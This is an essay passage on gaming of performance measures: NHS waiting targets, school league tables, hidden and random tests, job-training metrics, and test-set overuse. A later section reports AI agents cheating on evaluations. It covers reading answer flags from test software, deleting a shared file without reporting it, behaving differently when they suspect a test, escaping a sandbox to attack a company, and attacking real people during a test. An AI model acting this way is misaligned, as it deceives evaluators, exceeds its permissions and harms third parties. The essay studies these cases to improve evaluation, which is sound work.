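In a second paper, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, the same team looked at how long treated patients had waited, and at what else might have suffered. They report that the policy cut the average wait by 13 days. Their estimates can be split into what happened in each country, apart from a yearly trend that the two shared:

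| Change in wait (days) | Scotland | England | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest tenth of waits (10th percentile) | −0.7 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Median | −2.2 | −1.2 | +1.0 |
| Average | +12.0 | −0.7 | −12.7 |
| Longest tenth of waits (90th percentile) | +48.2 | −7.3 | −55.4 |

Most of the estimated benefit comes from waits growing longer in Scotland, while the English average hardly changed. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that English waits would otherwise have lengthened as Scotland's did. That is plausible, because waits also lengthened in Wales and Northern Ireland, but the result is weaker than a 13-day fall suggests, and the typical patient gained nothing.

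There was surprisingly little evidence of damage elsewhere. English hospitals admitted 11% more planned patients than expected from the Scottish trend, without treating fewer emergencies or sending patients home sooner. Death rates within 30 days of admission fell relative to Scotland's for patients overall and for heart attack patients, and did not change significantly for emergencies as a whole.

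The team did find that hospitals took more people off their lists. They measured the pressure on each English hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would breach the target within three months unless treated. Compared with a hospital under little pressure, one under heavy pressure admitted about 400 more patients a quarter, removed about 180 more from the list without admitting them, and temporarily suspended about 70 more. Roughly three in ten of the extra patients who left the list for good therefore left without treatment.

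Some of these people would have died, recovered or gone elsewhere, and removing them keeps the list accurate. Propper and colleagues lean toward this explanation for the removals because death rates did not rise. But their quality measures cover patients whom hospitals treated, and they acknowledge that most of these measures would miss someone whom a hospital wrongly removed and never admitted.

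Wales provides a second comparison. *Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) found that the targets of 18, 15 and 12 months eliminated waits beyond each limit at a typical English trust. But in the scheme's first years, the number of people who had been waiting between three and nine months rose, which suggests that hospitals cleared the longest waits partly by leaving newer patients for later. Without this reordering, the average wait would have been up to a month shorter, though the effect had disappeared by the fourth year. Propper and colleagues had looked for reordering by checking whether urgent cases waited longer, and found no clear sign that the targets caused it.

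Besley and colleagues suggest that gaming stayed limited because the ratings covered death rates, readmissions, surveys of patients and staff, and inspectors' reports as well as waiting times, so a hospital that neglected care to shorten its waiting list might have lost stars. If they are right, multiple indicators worked in practice, which would answer Ridgway's doubt. But no group of hospitals had waiting-time targets without the other measures, so the suggestion remains untested. An earlier study also found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its intensive care.

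New Zealand had the opposite experience. In 2009 its government began pressing hospitals hard to meet national health targets, including one for emergency departments. In *Of targets, measures and the tricks to improving health system performance*, Tim Tenbensel, a health systems researcher at the University of Auckland, writes that emergency department stays became genuinely shorter for the first 18 months, probably saving hundreds of lives. After 2011, hospitals kept meeting the target mainly by opening short-stay units, and practices such as stopping the clock early became more common. He compares targets to steroids, which can bring dramatic relief at first but do harm when used for a long time. One possible reason for the contrast is that England lowered its waiting limit for planned operations every year, so a trick that got a hospital under 15 months was little use when the limit became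 12.

### What the comparison cannot separate

England's policy had several parts that took effect together. Targets became stricter each year, managers could lose their jobs, newspapers printed the ratings, and hospitals received much more money. Propper and colleagues say they cannot distinguish the effect of the targets from that of the sanctions. When they controlled for spending and staff numbers, the estimated effect shrank but did not disappear. It is harder to account for the possibility that targets work only when a hospital can afford more surgeons.

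The comparison with Wales narrows the possible explanations a little, because funding there grew at a similar rate and Wales also had waiting-time targets from 2001. The main difference was what happened when a hospital missed its targets. In England its chief executive might be sacked, while Welsh managers believed that failure would bring extra money. But the Welsh targets were also looser and less clear, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of sanctions.

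Bevan and Hamblin think that damage to reputation accounted for most of the effect, although managers in England also faced the threat of dismissal. They cite an experiment in Wisconsin in which researchers published a report on the quality of some hospitals, gave others their results privately and gave the rest no report. Hospitals in the public group made significantly greater efforts to improve. They did not lose patients, and their managers had not expected to, so embarrassment was the most likely motive.

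Later events in Scotland strengthen the case that accountability of some kind made a difference. According to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a summary of Bevan's research, Scotland eventually matched England's performance after it began to hold its health service more firmly to its targets. Bevan is not a detached observer, since he was on secondment to the health inspectorate when the star ratings began and led its contribution to them. But Propper's team independently reached similar conclusions about waiting times.

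This evidence weakens the case for weak incentives as a general remedy. Bevan and Hamblin argue that if nobody has a reason to game a measure, probably nobody takes it seriously. Their argument is consistent with the multitask model, because researchers found little sign that waiting-time targets displaced other work, at least in the outcomes they could measure. However, a national death rate can miss a great deal, as the eye clinic case shows.

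### School league tables in Wales

A second natural experiment removed an incentive rather than adding one. England and Wales both published tables of secondary schools' exam results from 1992, but Wales stopped in 2001 while England continued. Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2013), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, compared pupils' progress in the two countries before and after the change and found that Welsh schools became markedly less effective relative to English ones.

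The loss was almost two grades per pupil per year at GCSE, the exams pupils take at 16, according to the University of Bristol's *Naming and shaming schools works*. It was concentrated in the lower three-quarters of schools, with no effect on the top quarter. This fits the idea that publicity works through embarrassment, since a school near the top has little to fear from a league table.

The finding is harder to interpret because it rests on GCSE grades, which the tables also reported. English schools might have become better at teaching or at producing the results that the tables rewarded. A later summary, the University of Bristol's *The success of ‘naming and shaming’*, says that gaming by English schools did not drive the result. A test whose results neither country published would be a more convincing check.

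### Bevan and Hood's remedies

Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets because the alternatives, such as direct orders from ministers or special grants for favored activities, also had problems. They proposed four changes to make targets harder to game.

The first was to stop telling managers exactly what officials would measure and when. A hospital that knows the week of measurement can cancel that week's operations. Officials would still publish the procedure in advance and the full details afterwards, so the public could check that the assessment had been fair. Bevan and Hood compare this to a lottery, whose rules are public although nobody knows which numbers will come up.

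The second proposal, random monitoring, follows the same reasoning. For example, drivers may know where the speed cameras are, but not which ones are switched on or what speed will trigger them. Economists have modeled such schemes formally, but Bevan and Hood rely on the speed-camera example. They accept that unpredictability conflicts with an extreme ideal of transparency, but they think that ideal is unsuitable for monitoring performance.

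Their third remedy was to fill the audit hole with an independent body that would audit the data. It would need enough authority to ask awkward questions of ministers as well as hospitals. This is the most direct remedy for false records, but it would not have helped the eye patients, whose hospital had reported its figures accurately.

For that kind of harm they looked to inspectors who visit in person, as school inspectors do. Research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia had found that inspectors nearly always get a useful tip from staff during a visit. At Bristol, staff were distressed about the children's deaths, and a visiting inspector might have heard about the deaths long before the statistics were conclusive.

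Shipman's case shows why statistics alone may not be enough. A statistical method applied to old records would have identified him in 1988, ten years before he stopped killing. But when those records were made, he didn't know anyone would use them this way. He seems to have been able to stop when he thought people suspected him, so he would probably have kept his patients' deaths below any threshold he knew about. The method would also have flagged innocent doctors with unusually old or ill patients. Bevan and Hood therefore wanted random visits alongside the statistics.

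### What England adopted

The government took up very little of this while the ratings lasted or in the years just after. Officials moved away from uncertainty about measures and defined failure more precisely each year. They did close one loophole in the limit on waits for planned operations, which in the first year applied only on the last day of March. From 2002/03 they counted breaches at the end of every month, which made a last-minute rush less useful without keeping anything secret.

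The audit hole widened when responsibility for checking data passed to the Healthcare Commission, which had no staff based in hospitals. The system that replaced star ratings also relied more on self-assessment and less on visits. The effect was visible in ambulance data. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one service contacted fraud investigators, an audit found that six of 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately. Some had reclassified calls afterwards to suit the time achieved, a practice that inspectors had previously found hard evidence of only once. At the Wiltshire service, control-room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Inspectors had named the service among the worst offenders up to three years before, and it had changed leaders at least twice since.

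Other repairs were partial. A 2005 review specified when the ambulance clock starts but did not settle what counts as life-threatening. By 2007 the regulator had proposed auditing outcomes, including survival after cardiac arrest, much as Bevan and Hamblin had wanted. Large hospital inspections returned in 2013, after a scandal over neglected patients in Mid Staffordshire. The Health Foundation's *On targets* (2015) still urged national bodies to review targets regularly and to focus less on penalties and more on helping hospitals improve.

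In September 2025 the government returned to ranking NHS trusts, in league tables published quarterly. Trusts at the top get more freedom, and those at the bottom face intervention. Each trust's position comes from a single score that combines waiting times, finances and other measures. Bird and colleagues had advised against this kind of summary twenty years earlier.

The old argument about removals also returned in 2025, when NHS England, which runs the health service, paid hospitals extra to check their waiting lists and take off people who no longer needed treatment. Officials described this as keeping the records accurate, while critics objected that ministers were taking credit for a shorter list when part of the reduction came from deleting names. The length of the list can't settle the dispute, because it falls by one whether a patient has an operation or a clerk closes the file.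 An independent auditor could come much closer to settling it by telephoning a random sample of the people removed and asking whether they were still waiting.

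## Undisclosed measures and private tests in use

Ten years before Campbell published his law, he wrote *Unobtrusive Measures* (1966) with Eugene Webb, Richard Schwartz and Lee Sechrest. The book was about measuring people without their knowledge, and it was a protest against social scientists' dependence on interviews and questionnaires. People who know that a researcher is studying them may try to look good, or act the part they think the researcher wants. The questions can also change them, as when someone who has never thought about a local tax forms an opinion of it just to have an answer.

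A nonreactive measure avoids these effects because people don't know that anyone is taking it. Some nonreactive measures use physical traces, which are what people wear away or leave behind. At Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry, staff had to replace the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks every six weeks or so, while tiles elsewhere lasted for years. If surveyed, visitors might have named a more serious exhibit as their favorite. Researchers can also estimate how much people in a town drink from the empty bottles in household trash. Other measures come from archival records kept for another purpose, such as sales figures or death certificates. Researchers can also watch from a hidden position or leave a recorder running.

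All of these measures are crude. Tiles near an entrance wear out quickly whatever is on display, and clerks lose some records and never make others. Webb and his coauthors therefore wanted to use such measures alongside interviews, which have different weaknesses.

Like the census that Campbell trusted, such measures are safe only while nobody has much reason to influence them. If the museum set curators' budgets by the wear on their floor tiles, the curators could secretly scuff the tiles themselves.

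A manager who rewards people for their results usually can't hide that she is measuring them, but she can hide some details, such as which topics an exam will cover or how much each result will count. Economists have worked out when hiding these details helps.

### When to announce what will be tested

The economist Edward Lazear compared exams to speed traps. Suppose 20 police officers each watch one mile of a 100-mile road, and speeding is worth $10 a mile to every driver. If the officers' positions are secret, a driver has a 20% chance of meeting one on any mile. With a fine of $100, the expected cost of speeding is $20 a mile, so everyone obeys the limit on all 100 miles. With a fine of $40, the expected cost is only $8 a mile, so everyone speeds on the whole road. The police would then do better to announce their positions, because drivers would slow down on the 20 watched miles.

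The same arithmetic applies to a course of 100 facts and an exam on 20 of them. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 units of effort to a pupil. If the questions are secret, learning a fact is worth 2 units on average, so a quick pupil who needs 1 unit to learn a fact learns all 100, while a slow pupil who needs 4 learns none. If the teacher announces the 20 facts, both pupils learn only those 20. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, concluded that teachers should announce the exact requirements to pupils who find learning hard. In an earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), he also applied this to age, recommending clearly defined tests for younger children and vaguer ones for advanced students.

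In a class of 30 quick and slow pupils, secrecy about the test produces more total learning than disclosure if more than six pupils are quick, but the slow pupils then learn nothing.

There are also options between full secrecy and full disclosure. When the fine is $40, drivers obey once their risk of meeting an officer reaches 25%. Twenty officers can create that risk on 80 miles of road but not on 100. If the police announce which 80 miles they are patrolling but keep their exact positions secret, drivers obey there. Or the police could put 25 officers on the whole road on four days out of five and none on the fifth, as long as drivers know which days are patrolled. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, showed that random bursts of intense policing can be the best strategy for a force that wants to minimize crime. A health ministry could similarly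 announce that this year's inspections will concern infections and falls, but not which wards the inspectors will visit.

### Uncertain weights

An employer can also hide how much each result will count. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a worker with two tasks who knows which one she finds easier, while her employer does not. If both tasks pay the same, she does only the easier one. If she doesn't know which will pay more and she dislikes risk, she has a reason to do some of each.

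Suppose that a doctor finds careful diagnosis *c* times as tiring as speed, that *e₁* is her effort on speed and *e₂* her effort on diagnosis, and that her cost is ½(*e₁* + *ce₂*)². At the end of the year her hospital tosses a coin and pays her *b* for each unit of effort on the winning task and nothing for the other. If she has a constant aversion to risk *r*, and she works enough to do some of both, her best choice satisfies

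$$e_1 - e_2 = \frac{\log c}{r\,b}$$

The table shows what she does when diagnosis is 10% more tiring, so *c* is 1.1.

| Payment | Aversion to risk | Effort on speed | Effort on diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per unit on both tasks | Any | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2.1 per unit on one, by coin toss | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2.1 per unit on one, by coin toss | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 2.1 per unit on one, by coin toss | 0 | 1.05 | 0 |

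The doctor gets equally tired in both rows, but in the second the hospital gets both kinds of work. She does both to reduce her risk from the coin toss. A doctor who doesn't mind risk has no reason to do this and keeps doing only the easier task.

Ederer and his coauthors found that uncertainty beats transparency most easily when the employer badly needs both tasks and the worker strongly dislikes risk but only weakly prefers one task to the other. Errors in measuring the two tasks also matter less if they are small or tend to move together. The coin toss attaches a large payment to one noisy measure instead of small payments to two, so the noise in her pay has a variance of 4.41*σ*², where *σ*² is the variance of each measure's error. Under the certain payments, it would be 2*σ*² if the errors were unrelated and 4*σ*² if they were identical. The hospital has to compensate her for the extra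 risk, and the compensation is small only if the errors are identical. In the most favorable settings, the uncertain scheme removes the whole loss caused by the employer's ignorance.

These results come from models that assume the worker understands the probabilities involved. Bevan and Hood use the same reasoning to argue for publishing the details of an assessment only afterwards, but nobody has tested it on hospitals.

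### Private test sets and hidden tests for code

AI developers have a more basic reason to keep a test set private. If the questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model may recall an answer it could not have worked out.

Tests of code can also be private. Suppose a developer asks a model to write a function that recognizes leap years, and shows it three tests, for the years 2000, 2023 and 2024. The model could hard-code the right answers for those three years. The function would pass every visible test, but hidden tests on twenty other years would reveal that it was useless.

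The gap between the two pass rates is an imperfect measure of cheating, because ordinary mistakes can also produce it. A function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year also passes the three visible tests, but it fails on 1900. A model that finds the correct function on the internet, however, passes both sets of tests, so the gap is zero.

Hidden tests serve as a held-out grader, like the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments, only if their results do not affect the training reward.

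Cybersecurity tests need a different check because a model passes by finding a "flag", a secret string of text inside a computer system, and a flag obtained by cheating looks the same as one obtained by breaking in. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) therefore compared pass rates with an audit of all 1,518 transcripts from 22 leading models, each run on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the flag from the test software's files. All but one of the models cheated, and cheating inflated some scores as much as fivefold.

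Earlier audits had found far less cheating. Kouremetis reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) detected it in 0.3% of its logs from a similar set of tasks. Kouremetis contrasts such figures with the 37.1% of passes that involved cheating, but NIST's figure is a share of all runs. Passes that involved cheating made up about 15% of all Kouremetis's runs, which is still about fifty times NIST's rate. Differences in models, internet access and auditing could explain part of the gap. NIST warned that its transcript reviews might have missed cases and that its figures are not an absolute claim about any model's behavior. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, likewise treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds, because the AI monitor it uses to read transcripts misses some cases.

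### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The security company Gray Swan began publishing a comparison of cheating across models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test uses private items to keep them out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

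| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among the leading models means little. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

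Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than Kouremetis's, so their two sets of percentages are not comparable. In one Gray Swan scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent met its goal by crossing a boundary, though it did not steal an answer.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the agent may seldom cheat in general or may cheat less when it thinks someone is testing it.

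### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A private test hides its questions but not the fact that it is a test, which a model may infer from suspiciously tidy files, an invented company name, or a tool that returns nonsensical data. The hidden observer described by Webb and his coauthors would have had the same problem if visitors had noticed him. They could have changed their behavior without knowing what he was recording, which would have made his measure reactive again.

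AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. In 96% of AISI's test runs, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

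The figure makes a good test result hard to interpret, although a model that considers the possibility may not believe it or act on it. Suppose that a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 test runs and cheats in 10 of the 1,000, an overall rate of 1%. If suspicion makes no difference, it cheats about 1% of the time whether or not it suspects a test. But if all 10 cases fall among the 40 runs without suspicion, it cheats 25% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test.

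An evaluator could separate the runs by reading the model's reasoning, but the model doesn't always write its suspicions down. Anthropic researchers examined the internal activity of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and found unwritten suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from behavioral tests, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported a more demanding measure, which cheema (2026) examined in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. An AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a definite choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the essay, cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about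 how the choices changed. If awareness made the model more careful, its test results make it look better than it is, and readers need to know by how much. For cheema, the goal is "evaluation invariance", meaning that a model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

Experiments can measure the effect by changing what the model believes. OpenAI did something close to this when it told agents that a monitor was watching them, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the agents then wrote down markedly less of their reasoning. Interviewers know this kind of reactive effect well. It is also a problem for evaluators, who look for signs of suspicion in the written reasoning.

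Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

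A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one, since a model may behave well because it has identified a possible test. If it cheats anyway, we at least learn that identifying a possible test doesn't stop it from cheating.

Developers can try to make tests more realistic, but AISI found in one series of tests that every model, when asked, could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from records of real use. Developers can also examine real use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its newer models often recognize tests, and that the company also monitors models during training and internal use. Logs of real work are the closest equivalent AI developers have to worn tiles. They show what a model did when it was not being tested, but they come too late to prevent the first accident, and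 a model that has information about the logs may change its behavior.

### Fairness, outside checking and leaks

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a test. A hidden coding test with an error may fail correct programs, and the developers who could spot the error can't see the test. A teacher who distrusts an exam can at least read it afterwards. Gray Swan tries to compensate by publishing its results for each model and environment and inviting people to report errors, but readers still have to trust the company's choice of scenarios. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest, while also selling private evaluations to AI developers.

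A dispute over the mathematics test FrontierMath shows why it matters to know who has seen a test's questions. The research group Epoch AI introduced the test in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems, many of which would take specialists hours or days. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

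Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and admitted that it should have been more open with its contributors. It also planned to hold back the solutions to a separate group of problems. Nobody produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on the test. The released version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch ran it in April 2025, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI had trained on them, because OpenAI had tested a different version and had probably given it more computing power.

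A company that can see a test's problems can raise its score even if it keeps a promise not to train on them. It can write similar problems for training, or pick whichever version of its model scores best. The dispute would have been much smaller if Epoch had said from the start who could see what. A test's owner can publish that information without revealing any questions.

Private tests can also leak. As rewards for high scores rise, some teachers obtain copies of an exam before the test date, according to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, an account of research by the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt. AI agents can now look for the answers themselves. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked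 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the test's answers. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. An answer key therefore has to be secured against the model taking the test as well as its developer.

### Deterrence in people and in models

A hidden measure can improve people's work before anyone uses it. Lazear's quick pupils learn all 100 facts because they know an exam is coming but not what will be on it. A held-out grader has no such effect on a model in training. It gives no reward, so it cannot make any response more or less likely, and the model will exploit the visible tests just as it would without the grader.

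Engineers can get something like the deterrent effect of a speed trap by letting occasional secret checks affect the reward. Suppose code receives a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests, and in one run out of ten the engineer also applies hidden tests and deducts 20 if the code fails them. Code that only recognizes the visible cases then receives 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1 on average, so training discourages it. But because the hidden tests now affect training, they are no longer held out, and the engineer needs another set to find out whether the code has really improved.

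Uncertain weights affect a model differently from the doctor. She divides her effort because she dislikes risk, whereas standard training maximizes average reward. If an engineer rewards accuracy in a random half of the runs and clarity in the rest, the best policy is the same as under a fixed reward that weights accuracy and clarity equally. The model therefore has the same incentives as the doctor in the last row of the table, who does only the easier task.

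A model can also respond to a warning in its instructions, because it has learned in training how to follow instructions and what tests are. Kouremetis first told the models to solve the tasks legitimately and not to search for solutions. The harshest instructions added a list of forbidden methods and a threat of automatic failure. Together, these instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, four cheated more in response to a warning, and the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's software.

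The threat may have deterred the models, but the same instructions also told them what counted as cheating, and a model that had thought a web search was allowed would stop searching for that reason alone. Separating the two effects would require one set of instructions that lists the rules without a threat, and another that adds only the threat.

Private tests can still deter the people who build the models. A developer who doesn't know Gray Swan's 25 scenarios can't train a model on them, and has to reduce cheating in general or guess what the scenarios are like. Lazear's result suggests that a company that can afford the general fix has a reason to make it, while one that finds it too expensive may ignore the test, as the slow pupils did.

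## Replacing worn-out measures and refreshing test sets

Secrecy can delay gaming, but a measure can also wear out because everyone has become good at what it measures. Suppose the true four-hour share varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 96% of the variance in the published figures reflects real differences. If the weaker hospitals catch up until the standard deviation of the true shares is only 1 point, that proportion falls to 20%, so a league table mostly ranks hospitals by luck.

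The organizational researchers Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta named this problem the performance paradox in 1994. They argued that indicators gradually stop distinguishing good performers from bad ones, because performers improve, learn to game the indicator, or drop out if they do badly. Organizations therefore keep adding new indicators. ANZSOG, a school for public managers in Australia and New Zealand, describes the result as a weak correlation between indicators and performance.

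Hospitals' published figures become similar whether the hospitals have improved or learned to game the measure. The government can retire the measure as a success if hospitals have improved. But if they have been gaming it, patients are still waiting, and the replacement measure has to prevent the same gaming.

### Twenty years of changes in a job-training program

*Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) traces two decades of such replacements in a US program. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, more than 620 local centers trained disadvantaged people for work, and centers that met their performance standards received slightly larger budgets. The Department of Labor wanted to reward centers for raising trainees' earnings, but that requires estimating what trainees would have earned without the training. A randomized study of only 16 centers took seven years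 and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The department therefore used simpler measures, chiefly the share of trainees who had a job on the day the center closed their case.

This let each center choose the day. Under an earlier program, centers had kept some cases open for two or three years after their last contact with the trainee, so the department now made them close a case after 90 days without training. Within that limit, centers usually closed a case immediately if the trainee had a job when training ended, on the day the trainee found a job if that came later, and on day 90 otherwise. Suppose 50 of a center's 100 trainees have jobs when training ends, and 12 of the others find work within 90 days but soon lose it. The center reports 62%, although perhaps only half its trainees had a job at any one time. Courty and Marschke estimate that the average reported rate would have been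 20% lower if centers had reported on the last day of training.

Waiting might have helped some trainees, so the delays alone don't prove gaming. When centers close cases at the end of the financial year is better evidence. Suppose a center needs a rate of 64% and has placed 65 of the 100 people whose cases it has closed, with ten cases still open, all of them unemployed people. Closing those ten now would lower its rate to 59% and lose it the award, so it does better to wait until next year. A center far above its standard, or too far below to reach it, does better to close them now so that they don't lower next year's rate.

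Centers tended to follow this pattern, which is hard to explain by trainees' needs. The centers that followed it most also produced the smallest earnings gains. Courty and Marschke think managing the calendar took resources away from training, although badly run centers may have been more inclined to game the measure.

In 1990 the department switched to measures of trainees' employment and earnings over the three months after a center closed their cases. It also dropped a measure of cost per trainee placed in a job, which had discouraged longer courses. When Courty and Marschke surveyed managers in 1994, nine of the 11 who answered the relevant questions said that staff now monitored trainees until the three months ended. Some centers paid for childcare, transportation or clothes during that period, and some pressed employers to keep trainees on until the third month. One center telephoned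 trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13 but not afterward.

In 2000, a new law extended the period to six months. It also added surveys of trainees and employers, and a comparison of earnings before and after training. The comparison gives centers less reason to pick people who would have found good jobs anyway. But people often enter training just after their earnings have fallen, and those earnings would probably have recovered somewhat without help.

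These changes suggest that officials learned from experience, though slowly. Politics may also have played a part, since companies that sold classroom training had lobbied against the cost measure. Courty and Marschke later warned that earlier studies of the program, including one of their own, had relied on federal guidelines that only partly described the centers' real incentives.

The program also shows why officials can't avoid the problem by choosing better measures at the start. In Marschke and Courty's *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems*, the correlation between a measure and the true goal changes once the measure is in use. Before anyone rewards employment rates, the centers with the highest rates may well be the ones that raise earnings most, but afterwards they may be the ones best at timing. Officials therefore can't tell from past data how easily people will game a measure.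 They have to try it out, though they could start with a few centers, with real money at stake.

### How a test set wears out

A test set can wear out through repeated use even if nobody means to cheat. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on the same 1,000 questions and keeps the one that scores higher, which may have won by luck. If she builds the next version on the winner and repeats this many times, the luck accumulates, and the score becomes a poor guide to how the model would do on new questions.

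In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how large this effect can be. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than half the time. They split the data equally into a training set and a test set. Their simulated analyst kept only features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations. The combination predicted the label correctly over 63% of the time on the test set, but only half the time on fresh data.

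*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a deliberate version of this. On competition sites such as Kaggle, teams submit predictions that are scored on a public leaderboard. Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 yes-or-no answers. A team that knows nothing about the subject can submit 1,000 sets of random guesses and keep the roughly 500 that score above 50%. For each question, it then submits the answer most of those 500 gave. By a rough calculation, this submission would score about 61% on the leaderboard.

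Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is to tell the team less:

1. The organizer chooses a step size, such as one percentage point.
2. The team submits its predictions, and the organizer works out the score privately.
3. If the score beats the last reported score by more than one step, the organizer reports it, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, the organizer repeats the last reported score.

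| Submission | Actual score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 70% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 70% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 71% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 71% |
| 5 | 73.1% | 73% |

The team can't tell that its fourth submission was much worse than its second. Random guesses rarely beat the best score so far by a full step, and each success makes the next one harder, so the attack gains very little. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error that an attacker can cause grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 10,000 submissions can cause up to ten times as much error as 100. With the Ladder, the worst-case error for *k* submissions and *n* questions is proportional to

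$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The same increase in submissions therefore raises the error by only about 26%. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later used randomness to make the error shrink faster as the test set grows.

The Ladder gives an honest team no credit for a small but real improvement. This mattered little when Blum and Hardt applied a version of it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest. The top ten changed only slightly, and the differences were not statistically significant.

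Dwork and colleagues designed a "reusable holdout", which lets analysts check many findings against the same holdout (data kept aside for testing). A program compares how well each finding holds in the training data and in the holdout. If the two figures are within, say, four percentage points of each other, the program returns the training figure, which the analyst already knows. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. The analyst can check a huge number of findings if most of them hold up, but when the budget runs out, the program stops returning results and the analyst needs new data.

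### How much wear researchers have found

These results describe the worst case, and real test sets have often lasted better. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle contests as clear evidence that reusing a test set inflates scores. But *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that a later study compared reused and fresh test sets from about a hundred of these contests and found little sign of a substantial problem.

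Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, remade CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition tests that researchers had used for almost a decade. They collected new pictures from the same sources and followed the original instructions for labeling them. Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a much older model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

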